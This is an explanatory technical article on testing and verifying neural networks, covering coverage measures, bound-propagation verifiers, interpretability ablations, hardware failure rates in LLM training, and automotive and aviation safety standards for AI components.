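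Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage measures, old and new, on language models. For the classification tasks, they started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. One copy had a harmless change, such as "Htow" for "How", and the model still classified it correctly. The other had a change that made the model fail, such as "medicwne" for "medicine". If coverage is sensitive to errors, adding the misclassified copies should raise it much more than adding the correctly classified ones.

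Across all models and measures, the harmful changes raised coverage by an average of only about 0.3 percentage points more than the harmless ones (the paper gives both 0.28 and 0.32). In models that generate text one token at a time, for example, the share of neurons pushed outside their usual range rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 with the harmful ones. For several measures the difference was statistically significant, so it is probably real, but it is too small to be much use in finding errors. In BERT, a 2018 model, the original texts already covered 100% of the neurons at the lowest threshold, so neither kind of change could raise coverage there.

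One possible reason is that Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. If a neuron outputs 2 on one token and 0 on the other 39, its average is 0.05, which falls below even the lowest threshold of 0.25. They chose averaging because it reduces noise and works with every type of model they tested.

Coverage was better at measuring diversity. It rose with more varied texts in 26 of 33 combinations of model type and measure, and with a better balance of categories in 30, so it can help an engineer notice that a test set is too uniform. Using coverage to guide the search for new test inputs produced only 3 to 5% more errors. The models in the study date from 2018 to 2023 and have at most 7 billion weights, and nobody has shown that coverage works better on larger ones.

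### Proving a property for every input

A test set contains only some of the possible inputs, however high its coverage. Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range. The property must be precise, and it usually concerns the whole network's output, so no one has to specify what each neuron should do.

A common property is robustness. Let x₀ be an image that the network classifies correctly, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any pixel value. The network is robust at x₀ if, for every image within ε of x₀ and every wrong class,

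score of the correct class − score of the wrong class > 0

Because no computer can try all these images, the verifier uses bound propagation. This method starts with the range of each input and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer, up to the output. If the lowest possible difference in scores is above zero, the property holds.

The simplest version tracks only a minimum and a maximum for each neuron, and this can lose a lot of information. Consider

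y = relu(x) − relu(x), with x between 0 and 1

The value of y is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two terms separately uses only the fact that each lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible difference is then 0 − 1 = −1 and the highest is 1 − 0 = 1, so the verifier computes a range of [−1, 1] for y. This range is too wide because it ignores that both terms come from the same x. In a real network, thousands of neurons depend on the same inputs, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

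Linear bound propagation tracks how each neuron depends on x. For x between 0 and 1, relu(x) = x, so y = x − x = 0, which is exact.

The problem is harder when x can lie between −1 and 1, because ReLU then has a bend at 0. Simple ranges again give [−1, 1]. A linear method encloses the bend between two straight lines:

ax ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Using the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second gives

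y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − ax

With a = 0, the right side can reach 1, which is no improvement. With a = ½, it equals ½ for every x. The same steps in reverse give y ≥ −½, so the range shrinks to [−½, ½]. Modern verifiers search automatically for slopes that give tight bounds.

The remaining error disappears if the verifier splits the problem at the bend. When x is negative, both terms are 0, and when x is positive, both are x, so y is 0 either way. This method is called branch and bound because the verifier splits the problem into branches and drops a branch as soon as its bounds prove the property. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLU neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many neurons stay on one side of the bend throughout the input range and need no split.

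### What verifiers can handle

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools all seemed to be converging on linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in the other 1,082.

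The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows some of them.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, which classifies sentences | 4,000 | Reworded versions of a sentence stay in the same class | 1,080 |
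| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice follows set rules across ranges of five inputs | 186 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 200 |
| VGG16, which classifies photos | 138 million | The class stays the same after changes to one pixel or many | 18 |

The largest Llama 3 model has almost 3,000 times as many weights as VGG16, the largest network in the competition. Transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, are particularly hard to verify. The two in the table have two or three layers each, and the team that proposed them had to replace one of the usual operations with a simpler one.

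The safeNLP problems come closest to a chatbot. One of the two networks in safeNLP recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. It tries to prove that every point in a box around some reworded sentences gets the right class, but a new wording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

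A robustness proof also doesn't show that the network is accurate. The two vision transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For an image that the network misclassifies, a proof would only guarantee that it gives the same wrong answer when the image changes slightly.

The 2026 version of the competition's standard format can describe properties that compare two runs of the same network, which earlier versions could not. Engineers can now ask, for example, whether raising one input ever lowers the output. They still have to write the property themselves, and nobody knows how to write "gives a helpful answer" as a set of inequalities.

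Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Developers used Claude Code to write vibecheck, the competition's 2026 runner-up, over two months. The competition includes networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any tool that reports a proof for one of them probably has a bug. A wrong answer loses 150 points, and a right one earns 10.

### Proofs about real numbers

Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 + 1 can come out as 256, so a program can produce a total of 256 even after a verifier has proved that the total is above 257. The proof is correct for a mathematical model of the network, which differs slightly from the program that runs.

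Most rounding errors are much smaller than this, but they matter when an output is close to the limit. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of a millionth. With the tolerance, 19 of the 747 proofs claimed by one tool, NNV, and 18 of the 926 claimed by another, CORA, counted as wrong.

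These tools had not necessarily made mistakes. If a property requires an output below 1 and the highest possible output is 0.9999999, the property holds, but with a tolerance of a millionth that output counts as a violation. In 2026, the organisers therefore required a counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly, and calculated the output with one fixed version of the software on a CPU. If the output violated the property only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result no longer counted against another tool's proof.

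Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the official calculation also rounds. PyRAT came third, and its developers say that its proofs on a CPU are valid for floating-point arithmetic. A proof about a deployed network would also have to cover the number format and the order of addition, both of which a compiler may change. It would still assume that the chip works.

### Circuits and ablation

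Verification can prove a property without explaining why it holds. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a trained network do. They often express the result as a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that they think produces a particular behaviour. A circuit describes what each of its parts does after training, so it serves as something like the missing specification.

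When given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, an early language model, predicts "Mary". In a well-known study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that select which earlier tokens to use. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name into the answer.

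Researchers test such a claim by ablation, which means replacing a part's output with something uninformative. If the circuit is right, disabling its parts should destroy the behaviour, and disabling everything else should leave it intact. The choice of replacement can change the result. Suppose a head outputs about 5 for every text, and later layers rely on that. Replacing the 5 with 0 may ruin the answer, although the head carries no information about names. Replacing it with its average over many texts avoids this misleading result because the output stays at about 5. Researchers can also substitute the head's output from a different sentence, such as one with other names.

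Backup components can mislead an ablation test, just as backup links can hide a fault in a network of servers. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, other heads did much of the copying instead. If two heads could each supply the name alone, disabling either one would change nothing, and a researcher who tested heads one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every pair among 144 heads takes 10,296 experiments, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test.

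### A microprocessor as a test case

Such methods are hard to check when nobody knows the right explanation. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with a design that engineers fully understand. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

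In one experiment, researchers disabled each transistor in a microprocessor in turn and checked which of three games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling some of the remaining 385 stopped only one game. These transistors do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that happened to matter in only one of the games. A neuroscientist with similar results from a brain might wrongly conclude that the transistors that stopped only *Donkey Kong* were responsible for that game.

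Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. Some switched on and off in step with pixel brightness on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Other analyses found real structure, such as the chip's clock signal, but none came close to explaining how the chip processes information.

The study is strong evidence that a part can be necessary for a behaviour without having that behaviour as its function. The same applies to a circuit in a language model that researchers have tested on only one kind of sentence. The comparison is limited because Jonas and Kording mostly copied methods designed for brains, where researchers can record only some cells and can rarely control them precisely. In a neural network, researchers can read and replace any value and repeat the experiment as often as they like. They can also build test networks with Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and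 colleagues, 2023), which turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so they know in advance which explanation an interpretability method should find. These networks are tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may not work on trained networks.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers, aiming to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

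Trying every input would prove this without any understanding of the network, but four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. If a researcher believes the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it to the output, they can check those two steps separately. For the first, they check how much more attention the larger number in each pair gets, which takes 64², or 4,096, comparisons. For the second, they check how well the network copies each number. Together, the results give a guarantee for all 16.8 million inputs.

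If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the guarantee will be weak. For a network that is right 99% of the time, one explanation might lead to a proof that it is right at least 90% of the time, and another to a proof of at least 40%. If the proofs are about equally long, the first explanation captures more of what the network does. Researchers can therefore score an explanation without knowing the true one, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this works for mechanistic explanations found by any method.

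The main obstacle resembles the problem with simple ranges in bound propagation. An explanation never fits exactly and leaves a small error, with no apparent pattern, in each part of the network. A proof has to cover the case where all these errors are at their worst at once. If three parts are each off by up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 0.3, although in practice the errors may largely cancel. Gross and colleagues call these compounding structureless errors and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees.

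Their networks had a single attention layer, without the feed-forward blocks of a normal transformer. They could not significantly shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they learned nothing fundamentally new from the proofs about how the networks worked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) did learn something when they applied the method to networks that could combine two rearrangements of five objects. Explanations that other researchers had published for such networks gave no useful guarantee, while a more complete one gave a strong guarantee for many of the networks. But there are only 120 ways to arrange five objects, so a computer could have checked all 14,400 pairs.

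## Failure rates and hardware evidence in safety standards

A proof about a trained network holds only while the chip running the network works, and every chip has some chance of failing. Safety standards for cars, aircraft and industrial machinery therefore require engineers to show that dangerous hardware faults are rare, or that the system will catch them. For a car's most critical functions, the limit is ten dangerous hardware failures in a billion hours.

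### From a failure rate to a clean run

The failure rate λ is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Electronic parts fail so rarely that engineers usually count in FIT (failures in time), which are failures per billion hours. A chip with 1,000 FIT has a λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its mean time between failures is 1/λ, which is a million hours, or about 114 years. This means that a thousand such chips will have about one failure among them every thousand hours, not that any one chip is expected to last 114 years.

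To find the chance that a chip runs for T hours without failing, divide the time into k short intervals. The chip fails in any one interval with a probability of about λT/k, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λT/k)^k. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λT). For n chips, the probabilities multiply:

P(no failure) = (e^(−λT))^n = e^(−nλT)

If a thousand chips, each with a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, run for T = 1,000 hours, then nλT is 1 and the chance that none of them fails is e⁻¹, or about 37%.

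The derivation uses the same λ in every interval, which implies that a chip that has run for five years is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Real failure rates tend to follow a "bathtub curve", which starts high as weak parts fail, drops and stays low, then rises as parts wear out. *SISSA* (2024), a study of faults and attacks in vehicle networks, notes that calculations under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronics, assume a constant rate throughout a part's life. This assumption fits ByteDance's GPUs poorly, since about 40% of the confirmed silent corruption cases in Zheng and colleagues' study first appeared after around a year in service.

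Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that chips fail independently, but a heatwave, a power problem or a firmware bug can affect many machines at once.

### Interruptions in large training runs

The best-known failure figures for AI hardware come from Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Training on 16,384 GPUs stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or once every 3.1 hours. People often quote 2.78 hours, but that figure counts all 466 interruptions, including 47 that Meta had planned, such as firmware upgrades. Zheng and colleagues repeat it as the time between hardware failures. Meta attributed only about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so the time between hardware failures is closer to four hours.

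The 16,384 GPUs ran for 21.2 million GPU-hours, so 419 interruptions amount to about 19,700 FIT per GPU. The count includes software bugs and broken network cables, so this is not the failure rate of the GPU itself. At this rate, a single GPU would have a 97.5% chance of running for the full 54 days without an interruption, while all 16,384 together would have a 0.04% chance of running for one day without one.

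Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, or 35%. (Meta's table prints 30.1%, but its counts add up to 419, so the percentage is probably a mistake.) *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 GPUs, in which faulty GPU computation had fallen to 7.4% of interruptions and GPU memory was now the main cause, at 22.9%. The team attributes the change to fixes for particular kinds of failure and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Drive failures rose to 30, from three in the Llama 3 run, partly because a firmware bug made storage drives read-only. An operator can therefore change the failure rate considerably without changing the type of chip.

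Meta's figures don't exactly fit the formula, which predicts that doubling the number of GPUs would halve the time between failures. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs should run for about 49 hours between failures, but *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours for a job of that size.

A similar gap appears at the other end of the scale. The job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs, with eight per server, should have one every 50 minutes, but Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes. Perhaps the larger cluster has more ways to fail, since its network spans several buildings. They measured a recovery time of ten minutes at this scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves only 44% of the time for training, compared with 80% if failures came every 50 minutes.

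### Silent corruption in FIT

Six of Llama 3's 419 interruptions came from silent data corruption, which gives about 280 FIT per GPU. AEGIS, ByteDance's system for checking calculations during training, found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, or about 510 FIT. The two companies counted different things, so the nearly twofold difference doesn't show that ByteDance's GPUs were worse.

| Training | What counts as an event | Events | GPU-hours | FIT per GPU |
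|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Interruption due to silent corruption | 6 | 21.2 million | 280 |
| ByteDance with AEGIS | Confirmed incident | 18 | 35 million | 510 |
| ByteDance with AEGIS | Incident with a visible failure | 3 | 35 million | 86 |
| ByteDance with AEGIS | Faulty GPU | 13 | 35 million | 370 |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruption due to numerical errors or silent corruption | 37 | about 57 million | about 650 |
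| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Server responsible for these interruptions | 7 | about 57 million | about 120 |

(The 57 million is an estimate from the total number of interruptions and the rate per server, again with eight GPUs per server.)

Meta counted only corruption that interrupted its job, while AEGIS looks for wrong results directly. If ByteDance had counted only the three incidents with a visible failure, its rate would have been less than a third of Llama 3's. A higher FIT figure can therefore mean worse hardware or a better detector. The companies also screened their GPUs differently before training.

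The last two rows of the table show that these events are far from independent. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers out of about 4,000. Tracing them took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. After those seven servers were removed, an operator who used the 650 FIT to predict next month's interruptions would probably predict too many.

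The counts are also small. With six events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 100 to 620 FIT. With 18 events, it is about 310 to 810 FIT, and it should be wider because some of Lei and colleagues' incidents came from the same GPU. The ranges overlap, so chance alone could explain much of the difference. These rates also exclude corruption that nobody detected.

*Gemini* (2023) gives an expected rate of one silent corruption event every week or two. This rate is for a whole training run, so calculating a FIT figure would require the number of chips. Llama 3's six cases average one every nine days, which is in the same range, although Google used its own TPUs.

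For a later model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because of suspected corruption, and that 6% of the repeats confirmed a hardware fault. That is about one confirmed fault per 6,700 steps. At 20 seconds per step, the average in Meta's largest runs, there would be one every 37 hours. Google's steps may be longer or shorter, but the better checks probably explain part of the higher frequency.

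### The three hardware metrics of ISO 26262

Engineers who train AI models measure failure rates mainly to avoid wasting time. In a car, a wrong result can injure someone, so ISO 26262 sets limits on failure rates in advance. A safety goal might be that power steering must never turn the wheel by itself. The standard assigns each goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest.

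Engineers then sort the possible hardware faults by how they could violate the goal. A single-point fault can violate it alone, and nothing in the system guards against it. A residual fault can also do so alone, because a safety mechanism exists but misses it. A latent fault stays hidden and does no harm at first, but it becomes dangerous when a second fault occurs. A broken alarm is the typical example.

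If λ_SPF, λ_RF and λ_L are the rates of these three kinds of fault and λ is the total rate for each part, the first two metrics are

single-point fault metric = 1 − Σ(λ_SPF + λ_RF) / Σλ

latent fault metric = 1 − Σλ_L / Σ(λ − λ_SPF − λ_RF)

The first metric is the share of the total failure rate that comes from faults that can't violate the safety goal on their own. *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* points out that this metric counts faults as safe even if they can violate the goal in combination with another fault, which is probably why the standard has a second metric for them.

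The third is the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), the average rate per hour at which random faults violate the goal. If λ_DPF is the rate at which two faults do so together, then approximately

PMHF = Σλ_SPF + Σλ_RF + λ_DPF

At ASIL D, the single-point fault metric must be at least 99%. The target for the latent fault metric is at least 90%, according to *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, an online guide. The PMHF must be below 10 FIT (Das and Taylor, 2016, *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*).

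Suppose a chip has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, all of it dangerous, and its safety mechanisms have a diagnostic coverage of 99%. They detect or control 990 FIT, which leaves

1,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 10 FIT

The chip's single-point fault metric is 1 − 10/1,000 = 99%, which just meets the requirement. But the PMHF must be below 10 FIT, so the chip narrowly fails with 10 FIT, even before counting the sensors, power supply and other parts that share the limit. Coverage of 90% would leave 100 FIT, ten times the limit, while 99.9% would leave 1 FIT and room for the rest of the system.

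Das and Taylor work through a power steering system in which a fault in the motor's driver chip could turn the wheel. They estimate the driver's failure rate at 28 FIT. A current check detects 90% of its faults and opens a relay to cut the power, which leaves 2.8 FIT undetected. The relay could also be broken, so the system tests it at each start. A driver fault and a relay fault together would be dangerous, but in their full calculation for such a part, these pairs contributed only 0.02% of the probability of failure. Nearly all of it came from faults that the current check missed, so the result depends mostly on the estimated percentage of faults that the check detects.

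The failure rates usually come from handbooks. A manufacturer that wanted to show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a chip's failure rate is below 10 FIT would need about 300 million hours of operation without a failure, for example by running 10,000 chips for more than three years. Das and Taylor warn that handbook data vary widely, and that analysts tend to treat two events as independent because they drew them separately. They call the analysis "neither a formal proof nor a validation of safety".

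The result also depends on what the analyst includes. In Texas Instruments' calculation tool, the customer marks which parts of the chip are safety-related and selects the diagnostics, so two customers can get different figures for the same chip. Both figures may be right if the customers use the chip for different purposes.

Data-centre GPUs are far from meeting these limits. If every detected case of silent corruption violated a safety goal, Llama 3's 280 FIT would be 28 times the limit for ASIL D. However, many wrong values in a network do no harm, and Meta's data-centre GPUs had no such target. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) also argues that many of the standard's detailed techniques become very burdensome or impossible on the powerful, complex hardware that self-driving cars need.

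### Lockstep processors and self-test

A processor with 99% coverage needs a way to detect its own errors. A lockstep processor runs the same instructions on the same inputs in two cores, and a comparison circuit raises an alarm within a few clock cycles if their outputs differ. Designers often run the second core a cycle or two behind the first, so that a brief voltage dip affects the two cores at different points in the program.

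As with duplicate training runs, a mismatch between lockstep cores doesn't show which one is wrong, so a system with only two cores has to restart or switch to a safe state. Lockstep also misses mistakes that both cores share. It suits small control processors much better than large accelerators because of the cost of the second core.

A self-test takes less hardware. The processor pauses at start-up, or regularly during operation, and runs patterns with known answers. The test catches only permanent faults that its patterns reach, and only when it runs. If a car tests a chip once an hour and a fault appears ten minutes after a test, the chip may give wrong results for 50 minutes, which is far too long for a chip that controls the brakes. Self-tests are more useful for finding latent faults, such as a lockstep comparison circuit that has stopped raising alarms.

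Safety mechanisms add circuits that can themselves fail. *ISO 26262 fault analysis in safety mechanisms*, a conference presentation, divides these mechanisms into active and passive parts. The circuit that repairs bits in ECC memory is active, and can corrupt correct data if it breaks. A lockstep comparison circuit is passive, and if it misses a mismatch, it does harm only if one of the cores is also wrong.

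### Where the learned function fits

All these metrics concern random hardware faults. A programming error is a systematic fault, meaning the same conditions produce it every time, so FIT is the wrong unit for it. Under ISO 26262 and similar standards, developers control systematic faults through written requirements, reviews and tests. A trained network can also fail without any fault in the chip or the program, because it learned the wrong thing.

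Take a car that uses a network to recognise pedestrians, and suppose it misses someone crossing the road.

- A bit flipped in the processor. This is a random hardware fault, and it counts towards the PMHF.
- The compiler mistranslated an operation. This is a systematic fault, which the development process should have prevented.
- The network had rarely seen a person pushing a bicycle, and classified this one as background. The chip and the compiler did exactly what they should.

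Lockstep would probably catch the first case, but in the third, both cores would miss the same pedestrian and their outputs would match. The chip's 99% diagnostic coverage provides no evidence about such mistakes.

ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO published in December 2024, covers the development of AI components for road vehicles, including their safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use. It builds on ISO 26262 for hardware and software faults. It sets no failure limit that an engineer could apply to any neural network, comparable to the 10 FIT limit (10 failures per billion hours) for hardware.

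ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, serves a similar purpose across industries. It sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, TS 22440, to follow it.

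IEC 61508, the general standard behind much of this, covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and ISO 26262 is based on it. The version in force dates from 2010. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the hardware part of the next edition, lists new requirements on diagnostics and common-cause failures. It also lists the move of the semiconductor material to a separate part. The software part will have a separate annex on "data driven systems", according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*. In the 2010 edition that term refers to software that engineers configure with tables of data, so the annex may have little to do with trained networks.

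In aviation, DO-254 has guided the design of airborne electronic hardware since 2000. It calls for more evidence about parts whose failure would have worse consequences, but that evidence concerns how engineers design and verify the part. The numerical limits on failure rates come from the aircraft's safety assessment, under which a catastrophic failure should occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 1 FIT.

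For machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has developed a concept called learning assurance, which covers the data, the training and the verification of the trained model. A joint SAE and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is meant to turn such ideas into a certification process. Garcia (2024), in *Verifying and validating AI in safety-critical systems*, gives the reason for a new standard, which is that the existing one for airborne software can't always address the challenges AI poses. (Garcia's employer, MathWorks, sells verification tools.)

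| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | 2010 edition in force; final vote on edition 3 due to close in November 2026 |
| ISO 26262 | Electronics in road vehicles | 2018 edition in force; next edition a working draft in March 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in January 2024; successor TS 22440 in development in 2025 |
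| DO-254 | Airborne electronic hardware | In use since 2000 |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Second concept paper in March 2024; proposed rules in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Certification of aviation products with AI | In development in November 2024 |

The dates for IEC 61508 could still slip. *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, from the Albanian standards body DPS, records that the final text of the software part was ready for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*. ISO 26262 is further behind. Work on its hardware part began in October 2024, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, and DPS's *ISO/WD 26262-1.2* lists the vocabulary part as a working draft. Chip makers will therefore be using the 2018 metrics for some time.

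New standards may not be enough to qualify today's networks. The National Academies conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. A network can have a low average error and still do badly on rare cases, which may be the ones a safety engineer cares about most. The report recommends redesigning the components to keep a verified level of accuracy under all intended conditions.

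### Faults that someone causes on purpose

Failure rates are based on the assumption that faults occur regardless of their consequences, which is false when an attacker chooses which faults to cause. *GPUHammer*, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, showed that a program running on a GPU could flip bits in the GPU's memory, and that such flips could sharply reduce a neural network's accuracy.

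Suppose random flips occur once in 1,000 hours on some machine, and one bit in a million is so important that flipping it would ruin the model. Random flips would then ruin the model at a rate of

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 1 FIT

An attacker who can flip the right bit needs to do it only once. The rate of harm then depends on how many people try, how skilled they are and whether they can run programs on the machine. No handbook of component failures has figures for these. The failures are also not independent, because an attack that works on one GPU may work on every other GPU of the same type.

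ECC makes such attacks harder, but its coverage of random faults doesn't directly apply to them, because an attacker can aim for several bit flips in the same word, while random flips are usually isolated. A chip could meet the 10 FIT limit and still be vulnerable to these attacks, so engineers need separate security evidence, such as tests in which people try to cause faults and limits on who can share the GPU.

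## Why tested parts do not settle how the system behaves

Suppose every test so far has gone well, from the memory cells up to the model server. To conclude that the whole system is safe, engineers still need an argument that joins the results together. One precise way to write such an argument uses contracts. Each part i has an assumption A about its inputs and surroundings, and a guarantee G that it keeps as long as A holds. For n parts in an environment E, the argument that the system has a safety property S needs three steps:

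1. A_i implies G_i, for every part.
2. E and the guarantees of the other parts together imply A_i, for every part.
3. E and G_1 to G_n together imply S.

A water heater must never heat its water above 75°C. Its thermometer is accurate to within 1°, as long as the water is between 0° and 100°. The controller cuts the power within one second of a reading above 70°, as long as the readings are that accurate. The element warms the water by at most 2° per second if the tank is full. The reading passes 70° by the time the water passes 71°, and the water can gain 2° more before the power goes off, so it never exceeds 73°.

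Tests of the three parts support only the first step. If nothing keeps the tank full, it may drop to a third full, and the element then heats the water by 6° per second. The water can reach 77° even though every part works as it did in its test.

The thermometer's accuracy depends on the water staying below 100°, which in turn depends on the thermometer working. We can avoid circular reasoning by working forward in time. The water starts cold, and as long as it has stayed in range so far, the reading is accurate now, so the controller will keep the water in range for the next second.

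### Where the argument works

seL4 is the core of an operating system, and controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory. (Engineers call this core a kernel too, but it has nothing to do with the kernels that run on GPUs.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, gave a computer-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what a mathematical specification requires. Later proofs showed that a correctly configured seL4 stops programs from changing or reading one another's data without permission. In a US military research programme, Boeing ran it on an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who started with full control of one section of the helicopter's software could not break into the rest.

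The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, some hand-written machine-level code and the hardware were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors, but the proof still depends on correct hardware. If a chip miscalculates, that assumption is false and the theorem no longer applies. Chip tests therefore provide evidence for one of the proof's assumptions.

A learned model doesn't fit into the argument so easily, because nobody can write down its G. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that engineers can make hardware and ordinary software extremely reliable because they have specifications to work from, and that this is unlikely for machine learning. The missing specifications of single neurons are part of the same problem. What developers can offer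 is an error rate:

error rate = Σ (probability of input x in use), over all x that the model gets wrong

A component's error rate depends on how often each kind of input comes up. Suppose a network that recognises pedestrians errs on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. If 10% of the test images are night scenes, its error rate in the test is 0.59%. In a northern winter, half the images might be dark, and the same network would then err on 2.55% of them. Any guarantee based on the test therefore depends on the inputs in use resembling the test inputs.

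Another part has to make sure this assumption holds. The National Academies describe a detector that would check whether a car is still in the conditions it was designed for, such as a motorway in daylight and good weather. To recognise fog, the detector may need a learned network, which makes errors of its own. Unfamiliar objects are also hard to detect, because a network learns only the features its training task requires and may not flag an object that is new in some other respect.

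### Interactions and shared causes

Even parts with clear specifications can interact in ways that no test of a single part covers, like the GPUs that slowed down only when they calculated and communicated at once. Another example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its leg sensors could give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded. The software most likely registered this as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew about the false signals, but the software requirements didn't include an instruction to ignore them.

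In *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an advanced AI system is safe, developers first argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone, then look for ways in which several could cause one together. Twenty subsystems have 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so in practice developers can examine only the interactions they think of.

Redundancy has a similar weakness. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, and each misses 1% of pedestrians. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in 0.01% of cases. If they always miss the same people, it is 1%. Separate tests of the detectors are compatible with either figure. Engineers often assume that a share β of each part's failures has a common cause. If q is the chance that one part fails, the chance that both do is about

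βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q at 1% and β at 10%, this is 0.108%, about eleven times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. Nearly all of it comes from shared causes.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical guidance units on its first flight in 1996. Both had to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in 16 bits, which can hold numbers up to 32,767. The value was too large, and the units shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. Their software came from Ariane 4, which never produced values that large so early in its flight, and nobody had made sure that the values would still fit on Ariane 5.

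Running different software on each unit would help, but less than one might expect. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 programs written separately to meet the same requirements and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

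#### Better chips, same model

Invented numbers show how this applies to an AI system. Suppose the hardware fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour and the model makes dangerous errors at 10⁻⁴ per hour. If either is enough to cause harm, the rates add up:

| Change | Total rate per hour | Average time between dangerous events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,999.0 hours |
| Hardware ten times better | 1.00001 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,999.9 hours |
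| Model ten times better | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ | 99,900 hours |

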